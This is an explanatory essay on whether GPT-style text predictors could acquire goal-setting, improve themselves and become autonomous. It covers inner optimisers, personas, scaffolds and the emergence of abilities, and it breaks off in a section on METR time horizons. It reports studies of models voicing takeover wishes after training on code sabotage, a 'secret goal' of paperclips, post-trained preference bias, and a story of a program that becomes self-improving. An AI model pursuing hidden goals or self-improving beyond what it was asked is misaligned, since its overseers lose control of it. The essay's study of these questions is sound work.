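# Whether a general ability to set goals could emerge from a text predictor such as GPT and let it improve itself

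## What is the claim, and what does it mean for a text predictor to set goals?

GPT, short for "generative pre-trained transformer", is a family of AI models that OpenAI has built since 2018. The early models learned only to predict text, by estimating which word was likely to come next in a passage. As OpenAI made the models larger and trained them on more text, they became able to translate, summarise, answer questions and write computer code, though nobody had taught them each task separately. Some people concluded that the models would keep gaining abilities, and might one day gain a general ability to set goals and pursue them in any domain. A model with that ability could make improving itself one of its goals, and could end up as an agent acting for itself.

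The claim is a chain of five links:

1. (Prediction) Developers train a model to predict text and for nothing else.
2. (Growth) As the model gets larger, it acquires abilities that nobody trained it for.
3. (Goal-setting) One of those abilities is setting and pursuing goals in any domain.
4. (Self-improvement) A system with that ability can work on itself and become more capable.
5. (Autonomy) The improved system no longer depends on people to tell it what to do.

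Any one of these claims could be false even if the others are true. A model might get better at translation and arithmetic as it grows without ever developing anything like a goal. It might pursue goals well but be unable to improve itself, because building better models takes chips, data and months of experiments. Or it might rewrite its own code but stop working when nobody gives it a task.

The prediction link describes how the early GPT models were made, so only the other four links are in doubt. If, for illustration, each of those four has an 80% chance of holding when the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has about a 41% chance. A broken link would not show that autonomous AI is impossible, because engineers can build by hand what does not emerge on its own, and they have already done a good deal of that.

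### What a text predictor learns

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually followed, and then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the actual token would have received a higher probability. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss:

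loss = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave it based on all the tokens before it. A token with a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, since the logarithm of 1 is 0. The loss rises without limit as the probability nears zero.

Suppose a text begins "She put the" and continues with three tokens: "kettle", "on" and a full stop. The model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Each token's loss is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so the losses are 1.61, 0.69 and 0.11, for a total of 2.41. If further training raises the probability of "kettle" to 0.6, its loss falls to 0.51 and the total to 1.31. Training a GPT model on text repeats this process across an enormous number of sentences.

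The objective is therefore very narrow. It does not measure whether the text is true, whether it helps anyone, or what happens in the world afterwards. The model also does not write anything during this kind of training. *Simulators* (2022), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, points out that the model's predictions do not affect the text it sees next, so it has no direct incentive to steer that text.

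Skill at this objective is also a poor guide to skill at other tasks. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, compared people with models in two experiments. One measured how often the first guess was right, and the other measured how much probability the guesser gave the actual token. People did consistently worse than GPT-2-large and GPT-Neo-1.3B, which were small models even then. Yet language models, including far larger ones, were commonly thought at the time to be worse than people at answering questions and writing code.

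The training objective is narrow, but the data are broad. Training needs only text because, as the introductory guide *Language Models* (2023) explains, every word in a document already comes with the words before it. Nobody has to label the text, so developers can use almost anything people have written. GPT-2 learned from 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including web pages, reference works, technical documentation, source code and material that earlier GPT models generated.

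The same loss formula applies to all of this text, but lowering the loss takes very different kinds of understanding for different texts. Predicting a recipe better takes some grasp of cooking, and predicting a program's output better takes some grasp of what the program does. Much of the text also describes people who want something and work out how to get it, which is one reason to think that a model could acquire goals by learning to predict it.

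Early results supported the Growth link. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement of GPT-2, describes a model "trained simply to predict the next word" that could still do rudimentary translation, summarising, question answering and reading comprehension. OpenAI's researchers later gave its successor, GPT-3, definitions of made-up words and asked it to use each word in a sentence, with only a few worked examples of the same exercise as a guide. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that every sentence was at least plausible. For the verb "screeg", GPT-3 wrote about two people who "screeghed at each other", which is slightly awkward but has a believable past tense.

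Researchers call an ability emergent when larger models have it and smaller ones don't, though nobody trained them for it specifically. Using a made-up verb is very different from setting one's own goals, but it shows that a model trained only to predict the next word can do more than that description suggests.

### From base model to agent

People in this debate often confuse several terms that name different stages of building an AI product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these stages roughly as follows.

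A base model is a model that has been trained only to predict the next token. It continues whatever text it is given. If someone types a question, it may answer it or add more questions, because in some documents a question is followed by an answer and in others by more questions.

Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards. It includes fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on chosen examples, such as good answers to questions.

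Post-training also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, a person or program scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may reflect people's preferences or the result of a check, such as whether code passes its tests. Unlike next-token prediction, which compares the model's guesses with existing text, reinforcement learning trains the model on the results of its own outputs.

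A scaffold, which some researchers call a harness, is ordinary software around the model. It feeds the model results, stores notes, gives it tools and calls it again. A model needs a scaffold because it keeps nothing between calls. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the model as a "stateless inference engine". OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the example of long programming jobs, where the model runs out of room for text and the company's coding product, Codex, lets it keep notes and search through what it saw earlier.

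An agent is a model and its scaffold, taking a series of actions towards an end. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* uses θ for the model's weights and Σ for the scaffold, and the agent's behaviour depends on both. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents often comply with harmful requests more readily than the same underlying models do as chatbots. A model's behaviour in conversation is therefore not enough to predict how it will behave with tools.

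The division also matters for self-improvement, which here means that a system makes a lasting change to its own data, weights, code or tools and performs better as a result. The change can be made in the weights or outside them, and *SIA* (2026) presents a system built to do both. It defines the scaffold as all the fixed code and text in the agent, including the standing instructions and the program that passes the model's requests to its tools. Rewriting a page of instructions takes far less computation than retraining a large model.

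The GPT models that OpenAI sells in 2026 are no longer pure predictors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company trains its reasoning models through reinforcement learning, which teaches them to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. OpenAI has also worked with experienced professionals to create training data that represents real office work. Abilities that appear after such training may still surprise people, but it would be wrong to say that nobody trained for them.

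The claim now comes in two forms. The original is that a base model will start setting goals if it is made large enough. The current form is about whole systems, in which developers add post-training and a scaffold to a text predictor. Evidence for one form is often not evidence for the other. An agent that spends a day finishing a software project is weak evidence for the original form, since its developers trained it to finish projects. A base model that only continues text, however large it gets, is equally weak evidence against the current form.

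### Three things that "setting goals" can mean

Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents "are designed to pursue goals", and add that users often specify those goals in ordinary language. By that description, every agent on the market has goals. Whether it sets them depends on what "set" means, and a family dinner can illustrate the different meanings.

Suppose someone tells an AI assistant to book a table for eight o'clock on Saturday evening. The first restaurant is full and the second has room only at six, so the assistant tries a third. It is pursuing a goal, because it chooses actions that lead to a given end and changes them when they fail. A program that called the first restaurant and then stopped would have followed an instruction without pursuing a goal.

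Suppose a user asks an assistant to organise a birthday dinner for their mother. The assistant works out that it needs a guest list, a budget, a cake, and a restaurant without stairs, because an uncle uses a wheelchair. Breaking a given end into intermediate aims like these is subgoal-setting. The assistant has set goals in a real sense, since no person wrote them down. But each goal exists for the sake of the dinner, and the assistant would have no further reason to pursue it if the family cancelled.

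Finally, suppose nobody asks for anything. The assistant can read the family's calendar and messages, and it decides that the mother's birthday deserves a dinner, or that something else matters more. This is goal choice, which means deciding what is worth pursuing when nobody has supplied a goal.

The line between setting subgoals and choosing goals is not always sharp. If the family once told the assistant to "look after us", then the dinner it thought of unprompted is a distant subgoal of that instruction. The vaguer the instruction, the more the assistant relies on its own judgement, and with a vague enough instruction the difference may matter very little in practice. One can still ask whether a goal that a person supplied explains the behaviour.

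"A general ability to set goals" can mean any of these, and how it would lead to self-improvement depends on which meaning is used. If it means pursuing goals across many domains, the text predictor improves itself only when a person asks it to.

Subgoal-setting goes further and can lead to self-improvement. An assistant with a thousand dinners to arrange might well write itself a booking program, because better tools help with almost any goal. It would then have improved itself without anyone proposing it. This is the most important point in the claim's favour, since it means that the Self-improvement link does not need goal choice. But the example does not show autonomy, because the assistant would have no reason to go on programming without the dinners to arrange.

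Goal choice alone would bring a system most of the way to autonomy. It is also the hardest of the three to derive from predicting text, and the hardest to observe, because researchers usually begin a test of an agent by giving it a task. The fact that agents already set subgoals constantly doesn't show that they will soon choose their own goals.

### Where the claim came from

The text-prediction half of the claim took shape on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. In 2019 a contributor called Gurkenglas posted a few sentences there, titled *Implications of GPT-2*. *Simulators*, a Conjecture essay, quotes them in full as the earliest discussion known to its author of what would follow if this kind of prediction really worked.

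Gurkenglas proposed having a future GPT write one side of a Turing test, a conversation in which a human judge tries to tell a machine from a person. If the judge could not tell, people could use the same model to imitate AI safety researchers, let the imitations consult one another, and have them work on making AI safe. The post includes the Growth link but no model that sets goals. Gurkenglas recommended the predictor as a source of superintelligence that "doesn't automatically run into utility maximizers", which are systems that choose whatever actions best serve a fixed measure of value.

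Readers immediately disputed this. One asked whether GPT-2 was also a maximiser, since training had shaped it to minimise a loss. The reply was that training adjusts weights to improve a score, which involves neither a model of the world nor actions in it. The reader answered that the weights might implicitly contain a model of the world, and that a very capable version might then produce an output that causes many later runs of itself in which prediction is trivially easy. The other side called this "imagining ghosts in the machine", arguing that training favours accuracy only on the current token and that no loss is left to minimise after training. In the end, the reader thought the worry might fit better as one about inner optimisers, which are networks that come out of training with a goal that was not part of the training formula.

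That exchange still shows the main disagreement about the original form of the claim. The defenders of the predictor were right about the formula, but the formula does not determine what sort of network will be good at satisfying it.

The same thread contains a reason for sceptics to be cautious. One commenter was "pretty sure" that GPT-2 could not put four small numbers in order, and another later pointed out that GPT-3 could do arithmetic without any training in it.

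GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, led more people to take the idea seriously. It was over ten times the size of any earlier neural network, and the gains from size had not diminished. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern admitted expecting otherwise and argued that neural networks keep showing new abilities as they get more data and computing power. Even *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, a post that mainly gives reasons for doubt, called the general argument "a super important point".

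The closest version of this claim appeared in *Developmental Stages of GPTs*, which a contributor called orthonormal posted on LessWrong in July 2020. Orthonormal suggested that larger GPT models might pass through something like developmental stages. Two stages were still missing, causal inference (working out what causes what, rather than only what occurs together) and planning, and orthonormal guessed that GPT-6 or GPT-7 might be enough. Planning includes pursuing goals and setting subgoals, but it doesn't require the model to choose its own goals.

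GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026, so the guess has reached its deadline, at least going by the model's version number. The guess is hard to judge because OpenAI, on its launch page, credits reinforcement learning as well as the initial training. A model trained both ways cannot show what prediction and size would have done alone.

The self-improvement half of the claim is much older. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that such a machine would be "the last invention that man need ever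 make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

People now call the process recursive self-improvement, since each gain makes the system better at producing the next. AI companies also use the term for an AI that designs and builds its own successor, as in Good's main argument. Good had also come across a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. He didn't think this was a great obstacle, since the machine could improve itself bit by bit instead, "by acquiring new equipment".

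Good expected his machine to be a neural network that learned from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does, and handled ordinary language with ease, rather than a pure predictor. That is closer to the systems of 2026 than to GPT-2. His argument also assumes a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything, including chip design and AI research, which is the endpoint of the GPT claim. It therefore gives little support to the idea that adding one ability would start the process of self-improvement. The argument shows that the machine could design a better one, but whether it would do so depends on someone asking it to or on the machine having its own reason. Apart from his remark about the story, Good did not address that question.

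## By what routes could predicting text lead to pursuing goals?

The loss formula rewards only accurate probabilities, so any goals a text predictor pursues must come from somewhere else. People have proposed three routes. The model could pick up goals from the people who wrote its training text. Training could build a search process with its own aim inside the network. Or the model could have no goals and still give people plans that work, which they then carry out.

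### Goals borrowed from the authors of the text

Most writers want something from their readers. Someone selling a used car writes differently from someone warning buyers about it, so a model that can tell the two apart will predict the rest of the page better. One can write the prediction as a weighted average over the goals that the author might have:

p(next | context) = Σ p(g | context) × p(next | g, context)

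The sum runs over every possible goal g. The first factor is the probability that the author has that goal, given the text so far. The second is the probability of the next piece of text if the author has that goal.

Suppose either a seller or someone warning buyers wrote a page about a used car, and both are equally likely at first. The next sentence on the page is "Ask why the gearbox is new." The seller would write this with a probability of 0.02, and the other author with a probability of 0.18. Multiplying each by 0.5 gives 0.01 and 0.09, and dividing by their total gives new probabilities of 0.1 for the seller and 0.9 for the other author. If the seller would go on to recommend the car 70% of the time and the other author 10% of the time, the chance of a recommendation falls from 40% to 16%. A second sentence with the same likelihoods would make it almost 99% certain that the author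 is warning buyers.

The same thing happens when the model generates text, because its output becomes part of the context. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives the example of a model completing a sentence about the best evidence that rutabagas have some property. The model starts with no commitment to any author, but if it happens to produce the word "sentient", continuing plausibly requires it to predict what else a person who believes rutabagas are sentient would believe.

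The formula follows from the rules of probability and doesn't show whether a neural network learns to estimate anything about authors. Andreas tested this with an invented encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of statements, some believed a different set, and some believed everything in both, even where the two contradicted each other. Each article was a list of ten statements by a single author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles that weren't labeled by author.

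A simple classifier could then identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal activity at the fifth token. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type of author, 89% of its output matched that type's beliefs. So the network had learned to represent the type of author without labels, and that representation controlled its output.

These authors had beliefs but no goals. Andreas also describes a 2017 experiment that comes a little closer to showing goals, in which Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. One artificial neuron came to track whether the reviewer liked the product. The neuron's value predicted good and bad ratings with 92% accuracy, although the network had never seen a rating, and setting that value high or low made the network write praise or complaints. Intending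 to praise a product is a very modest goal, and the network acquired it from prediction alone.

The Conjecture essay *Simulators* distinguishes the model from the characters it produces. A good enough predictor can continue the story of a character with any goal, or of that character's enemy. The characters disappear when the scene changes. They also don't always achieve their goals. Ambitious villains in fiction often fail through one careless mistake, so a good predictor will sometimes write the mistake.

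Training a model to predict text rewards it for producing likely plans, whereas an agent needs plans that work. This seriously limits how well a simulated character could improve the model that runs it. If the character is a programmer trying to rewrite its own code, the model will produce whatever such a programmer would probably do, which may well be to get stuck.

Post-training can change this by favouring one character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a base model learns to play a vast range of characters, or personas, and that post-training mainly refines one of them, called the Assistant. On this view, a training example is evidence about who is speaking, like the sentence about the gearbox. When researchers trained a model to slip security holes into code, it also began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world, though nobody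 had trained it to do that. People who sabotage code are more likely than others to be malicious, so the training made malicious characters more probable.

Marks and colleagues also describe a goal that seems to come straight from fiction. When they began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips". An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a stock example in stories about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded this goal. The prompt left the model little choice but to name a secret goal, so the answer is weak evidence that it had one, though it is good evidence about the source of a model's goal when a prompt calls for one.

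Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on whose goal it would be. At one end, the model is an alien creature with its own goals, and the Assistant is a mask it wears. At the other, the model is like an operating system that runs the character but has no goals of its own. In between, post-training might add a simple mechanism that switches between characters to keep a user interested, even if no single character has that goal.

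In one relevant experiment, they wrote a message in the user's voice saying that a coin toss would decide the model's next task. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, and tails meant writing a program to help poison a city's water supply. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message from the point where the user announces the result, it wrote heads 88% of the time and tails 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks, it gave substantially higher probabilities to the outcomes it preferred, while the base model typically gave about even odds.

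The base model therefore showed no preference of this kind, and post-training produced one that affected even the user's lines. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a post-trained model is still a pure predictor. It fits the mask view, but also the milder explanation that the Assistant's traits carry over into everything the model writes.

### Search that training builds into the network

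*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes how a network could come to have an aim that doesn't belong to any character. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on some measure the system contains. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did all the searching. Most neural networks may be like the bottle cap, but training could also produce one that does its own searching, which is what readers of Gurkenglas's post meant by an inner optimiser.

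Search can pay off because it lets a network work out an answer when it needs one, so that training doesn't have to prepare an answer for every case. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model. Training has a total effort P to spend on N situations, each of which needs a completely different response. Building a search process that contributes x in any situation costs f(x), and training spreads the remaining effort evenly. The total for each situation is then:

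(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000, and building a search process uses 400 of it but adds 5 in each situation. With 10 situations, each gets 100 without search and only 65 with it. With 1,000 situations, each gets 1 without search and 5.6 with it. Search is better whenever there are more than 80 situations.

The toy model assumes that situations don't overlap, but those in internet text overlap heavily, since the same grammar and facts help predict millions of sentences. The enormous number of situations in internet text may therefore favour search less than it seems to.

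Search is also compact, and training tends to favour simpler solutions. A general method for solving mazes, for example, can be shorter than a list of every turn through one long maze. The reason that best fits text predictors, however, is that people search too. Looking for good moves helps to predict the next move in the record of a chess game. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a system able to reason about how people choose could use the same machinery to make its own choices.

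Training might not produce a search algorithm, because it adjusts the weights in small steps that lower the loss, and half a search algorithm may not lower it at all. A GPT model also does a limited amount of computation for each token, so a search inside the network can't run for long, although the model can write down intermediate results and read them back. Hubinger and colleagues wrote mainly about reinforcement learning and deliberately gave theoretical reasons rather than examples. Experiments on internal planning are needed to find out whether real predictors contain anything like such a search.

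If training did produce an optimiser, that optimiser might not aim at accurate prediction, because training scores the network's outputs and doesn't directly measure its aims. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in a maze where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things would score equally well. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, only the agent that seeks doors would still go to them.

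Evolution is a real example, though Hubinger and colleagues don't expect the comparison to hold up under close scrutiny. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people mostly care about things like food and company, which take much less thought to pursue. A child who cared only about passing on its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe might slightly reduce its chances of having children twenty years later.

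This argument has a gap when applied to text predictors. In the chess example, the network searches for winning moves because the player it simulates did. The goal still belongs to that simulated player, and the search has no further use once the game is over. To have a lasting aim of its own, the network would have to keep the same aim while predicting recipes, court judgments and football reports, and it is hard to see why that would lower the loss on most of them. Hubinger and colleagues give good reasons to expect some search in a very capable predictor, but much weaker reasons to expect that the search would serve one aim.

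### Plans that somebody carries out

The third possibility doesn't require the model to have goals. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (Veedrac, 2022) describes a fictional GPT model that developers have tuned to answer questions. It has no wants and no memory, and it can't think for longer than the equivalent of about ten seconds. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model recommends buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model replies with a short program that calls a language model to list ideas, calls it again to write code for each idea, and runs the code.

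The model could produce this program without wanting paperclips or anything else. It would only have to identify repeated calls to a language model as an effective way to try many ideas at once.

In the story, the user reads the program and doesn't run it. Veedrac then asks what would have happened if the user had run it. The program might have crashed, or ordered a dozen lots of paperclips. But one of the calls to the model might also have returned text pointing out that the attempts weren't coordinating, and suggesting keeping track of the time or storing results in a database. Later calls could build on those changes. The programs would then become a self-improving system, even though the model's weights stayed the same.

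This is the most direct route from prediction to self-improvement, since all the changes happen in the scaffold. It also explains the essay's title, which reflects Veedrac's view that the danger comes from very good answers to broad questions, and that agents are merely an effective tool that such answers will tend to rely on.

One reader objected that most highly optimised answers, such as an extremely precise measurement of a piece of wood, are harmless. Veedrac replied that a measurement is safe because the question leaves little freedom in how to answer it. Another reader complained that the essay treats planning and acting as separate, when in practice one has to keep thinking while carrying out a plan. Veedrac answered that the system in the story does work out its actions one at a time, as it needs them.

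A more basic problem is that a pure predictor gives a likely answer, which need not be the most effective one. After a question about paperclips, the likely answer is usually the name of a shop. The model in Veedrac's story has already had some tuning, and its prompt describes it as smart and helpful, so the story supports the current claim about whole systems much better than the original claim about base models. For current systems, the story has become more realistic with time. Veedrac's user stayed safe by not running the code, but coding agents now routinely run the code they write.

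As with the family dinner, though, the goal still comes from the user.

### Does prediction stop at human ability?

How much these routes matter depends on how capable a predictor can become. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that, contrary to a common view, a model trained on human writing could become cleverer than the people who wrote it, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it.

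Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The page's author can produce the line "8,633, 89, 97" by multiplying 89 by 97. A model that has just read 8,633 has to find the factors to predict the rest of the line, and with very large primes this is far harder than multiplying. Similarly, researchers writing a paper only have to report what happened in their experiment, but predicting the results in advance takes knowledge of how nature works.

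A critic replied that the difficulty of a task is a poor guide to what a system will learn from it. Human brains also predict what they are about to see and hear, and doing that perfectly would be as hard as perfectly predicting the internet. Trying to predict lottery numbers doesn't make people superhuman. A model with limited computing power will use it where it lowers the loss most. Yudkowsky answered that he was only rejecting the claim that imitation can't take a model past human ability, and the critic agreed with him on that point.

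So there is no ceiling at human level, but no guarantee that a model will pass it at any particular skill either.

A more capable model also doesn't automatically produce more capable characters. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who can predict which mistakes you will make, and who makes them when she plays you. A superhuman predictor continuing a mediocre engineer's work should therefore produce mediocre engineering. To get better work, someone has to write a prompt that makes it likely or train the model to produce it.

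### Does finishing long tasks involve wanting things?

*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (Soares, 2023) gives a reason to expect goals in any sufficiently capable AI, however its developers made it. Soares says an AI "wants" an outcome if it keeps steering back towards that outcome despite obstacles, regardless of what goes on inside the AI. Nobody says that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

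Long tasks in the real world are full of unforeseen obstacles. An AI that changed its target at each obstacle would rarely finish, so one that does finish such tasks must keep returning to the same target. This is what Soares means by wanting something, and he thinks it is almost a tautology that an AI able to finish long tasks wants things in this sense.

One reader objected that a system can be good at answering "Which action would get the most X?" without wanting X. It may be just as good at answering the question for Y, in which case people can change what it pursues by changing the prompt. Soares's defenders replied that no system can write out a long plan in advance, just as no chess program can list all its moves before the game begins, so something has to keep thinking as events unfold. The other side answered that people can ask the model again after every move.

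Much of this disagreement is about whether to describe the model or the larger system that uses it. A scaffold that repeatedly prompts a model for ways to get more X behaves, as a whole, as though it wants X. The model inside it may have no preference for X and could later be used to pursue Y. In the thin sense of wanting, even an assistant that tries three restaurants to book one table wants something, and Soares is right about capable agents almost by definition.

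The worrying part of Soares's argument is his second claim, that the target an AI ends up with may differ from the one its developers trained it on. Early humans behaved as though they wanted to spread their genes, but humans later invented contraception. Soares admits that he supports this claim with "even less argument" than the first. The claim's strength also depends on how an AI became persistent. People can read and change the target if the persistence comes from a scaffold that repeats the user's request. After long reinforcement learning, the target is instead somewhere in the weights, so tests of how steadily agents hold to their goals become much more important.

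A reviewer of the post pointed out that an AI can have more than one goal. It might aim both to finish a task and to act with integrity, and integrity could take priority when the two conflict.

### Can a predictor stay free of aims?

The most developed argument that pure predictors acquire no aims about the world comes from porby, a LessWrong contributor. Porby's *Using predictors in corrigible systems* (2023), about building AI that people can correct and shut down, distinguishes goals described in a model's output from the model's own goals. A predictor can write a scheming character's plans in detail without sharing the character's aims.

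Suppose a predictor had the goal of getting people to buy a certain car. To pursue it, the predictor would have to give words of praise for the car a higher probability than the preceding text justified, which would make its predictions less accurate and raise its loss. So a predictor whose probabilities are right everywhere cannot push for anything.

A shorter post by porby, *Implied "utilities" of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow*, explains why training might come close to this ideal. Next-token prediction compares every output with a correct answer. Far fewer aims fit this training than fit learning a game only from the final score, where many different aims could have led to the same win.

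The coin-toss experiment gives this argument some support, though it tested only one behaviour in one model. Saying heads 88% of the time because heads leads to a nicer task is the kind of bias that porby's pure predictor can't have. The base model typically showed no such bias, but the post-trained model did. porby had already warned that common forms of post-training make a model's probabilities less accurate, citing OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4.

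Hubinger and colleagues give the best reply. porby's ideal predictor is accurate on every possible text, but developers can only check the texts they have. A network could predict all of those well and still behave differently on a new one, like the agent that meets a blue door for the first time. Checking every token rules out some aims, but more than one will still fit the training data.

Goals could also enter through predictions that affect what they predict. If a trusted AI forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the forecast true. A forecast that the bank will survive might also come true. Since both would be accurate, accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the AI gives, and a goal could decide it. porby excludes such cases by assumption. They don't arise in ordinary training, where the text already exists, but they could arise once people act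 on a model's output.

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, wants developers to build a non-agentic system. In 2025, he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" with one part that forms theories to explain its observations and another that uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts would account for uncertainty. The system would treat human writing as something to explain rather than imitate. If someone writes on a website that a certain car never breaks down, the system would try to explain why they wrote it, perhaps to sell the car, rather than assume the claim is true. It would still model people's goals, but it would not need to continue the text as if it shared them.

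As Veedrac's story shows, a system with no aims could still answer a question about paperclips with a dangerous program, and anyone could put the system in a loop that asks it what to do next. Bengio also proposes using the Scientist AI as a guardrail that would estimate how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and block it if the risk is too high, but this would help only where people installed it. porby accepts that a predictor can produce dangerous instructions, and claims only that reaching that point would probably take a series of human mistakes, whereas an AI trained to maximise a reward could get there by default.

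## Do new abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

The Growth link requires larger models to acquire abilities that nobody trained them for. Those abilities could arrive gradually or suddenly, but much of the alarm about the claim depends on the speed. If models get slightly better at pursuing goals with each release, developers can test the change and decide whether to go on. If the skill is missing from one model and fully developed in the next, developers may not discover it until the new model is running.

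An ability can be unplanned without being sudden. GPT-2's translation, for instance, was unplanned but rudimentary, and later models improved on it.

### The case for jumps

Wei and colleagues made "emergent" a standard word in this debate with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the idea from physics to sociology, quotes their test. A model gets a prompt describing a task, usually with a few worked examples, and has to do the task without further training. The ability to do the task is emergent if models perform no better than random guessing up to a certain scale and much better beyond it. Scale can mean the number of weights, the amount of training data or the amount of computation.

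Wei and colleagues examined hundreds of results from several model families, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. On some tasks, accuracy rose almost in a step as the models grew, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025). Wei and colleagues also wrote that many abilities improve smoothly, some get worse with scale, and others never rise above random in any model. So even the work that started the debate doesn't suggest that new abilities usually appear suddenly.

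*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out a weakness in the definition. If companies had only built very large models, those models would have the same abilities, but nobody could call the abilities emergent without smaller models for comparison. Calling an ability emergent compares large models with smaller ones but doesn't explain where the ability came from.

### How scoring can create a jump

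In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the jumps might be a mirage caused by how researchers scored the answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that scores counting only perfect answers show sharp jumps, while the probability a model gives to the correct tokens improves smoothly and predictably with scale.

Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the answer counts only if every step is right. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the answer is right with probability p¹⁰. A model that gets each step right half the time solves about one problem in a thousand. At 70% per step it solves about 3% of problems, at 90% about 35%, and at 99% about 90%. A graph of the final scores would be almost flat and then rise steeply, although the model had been improving at the individual steps all along.

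This explains how a jump can occur without a sudden change inside the model, but the jump may still matter a great deal. For example, a program with one wrong line may not run at all. If improving an AI system took ten steps that all had to succeed, a modest increase in the success rate at each step could turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. Developers who measured the individual steps would have some warning.

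They can do this only for abilities they know how to break into steps and score. Subgoal-setting is a reasonable candidate, since someone can check whether an assistant's plan for a birthday dinner includes a guest list and a restaurant without stairs. Goal choice is much harder to score, because people don't agree on which goals an assistant should choose when nobody has asked it for anything.

### Sudden changes during training

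Some changes are abrupt even on a smooth measure. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2022 study in which Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning in 34 models. In-context learning is a model's ability to use what it has already read in a passage to predict the rest better. In every model with more than one layer, this ability rose abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Before this rise, the preceding text in a passage reduced the loss by less than 0.15, which means the model gave the correct token a probability at most about 16% higher.

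In-context learning is probably the best precedent for the claim, because it is useful in every domain, came from next-token prediction alone, and arrived quickly. But the change occurred early in the training of each model, including small ones, so it wasn't limited to the largest models. In a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, a change after the same number of tokens would be over within the first 0.05% of the text.

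The review also describes a view, associated with Du and colleagues (2024), that explains emergence by training loss instead of model size. On a difficult task, a model does no better than chance until its loss falls below a critical value, and then it starts to improve. A small model with enough training and a larger model with less might therefore reach the same ability at the same loss. Loss is fairly predictable, so developers could forecast when an ability will appear if they knew its threshold. For an ability that no model has shown, such as a general ability to set goals, nobody knows the threshold or whether there is one.

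*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) notes that researchers often call an ability "emergent" just because nobody explicitly trained it, whether or not it appeared suddenly. The paper also cites an argument that two familiar changes account for the supposedly emergent abilities: larger models get predictably better at using examples in a prompt, and post-training makes them better at following instructions.

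Krakauer and colleagues want claims of emergence to meet the standards of complexity science, the study of systems with many interacting parts. Complexity scientists are interested in whether a system has reorganised itself internally, for example by compressing many details into a simpler description that also works in new situations. By that standard, a steep rise in test scores is not enough to show emergence. Someone who thinks a model has acquired a general ability to set goals should be able to point to a change inside the model that serves goals in many domains.

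### Measuring goal pursuit by the length of tasks

Finishing a long task takes persistence, so the length of the tasks an AI agent can finish is a rough measure of how well it pursues goals. METR, a research nonprofit, measures this length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's method, which expresses a task's difficulty as the time a skilled person needs to complete it.

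METR pays professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then typically runs an agent six times on the same task, and in most cases a program decides whether the agent succeeded. The tasks mainly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out, METR's original method fits this curve for each agent:

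log(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂ t

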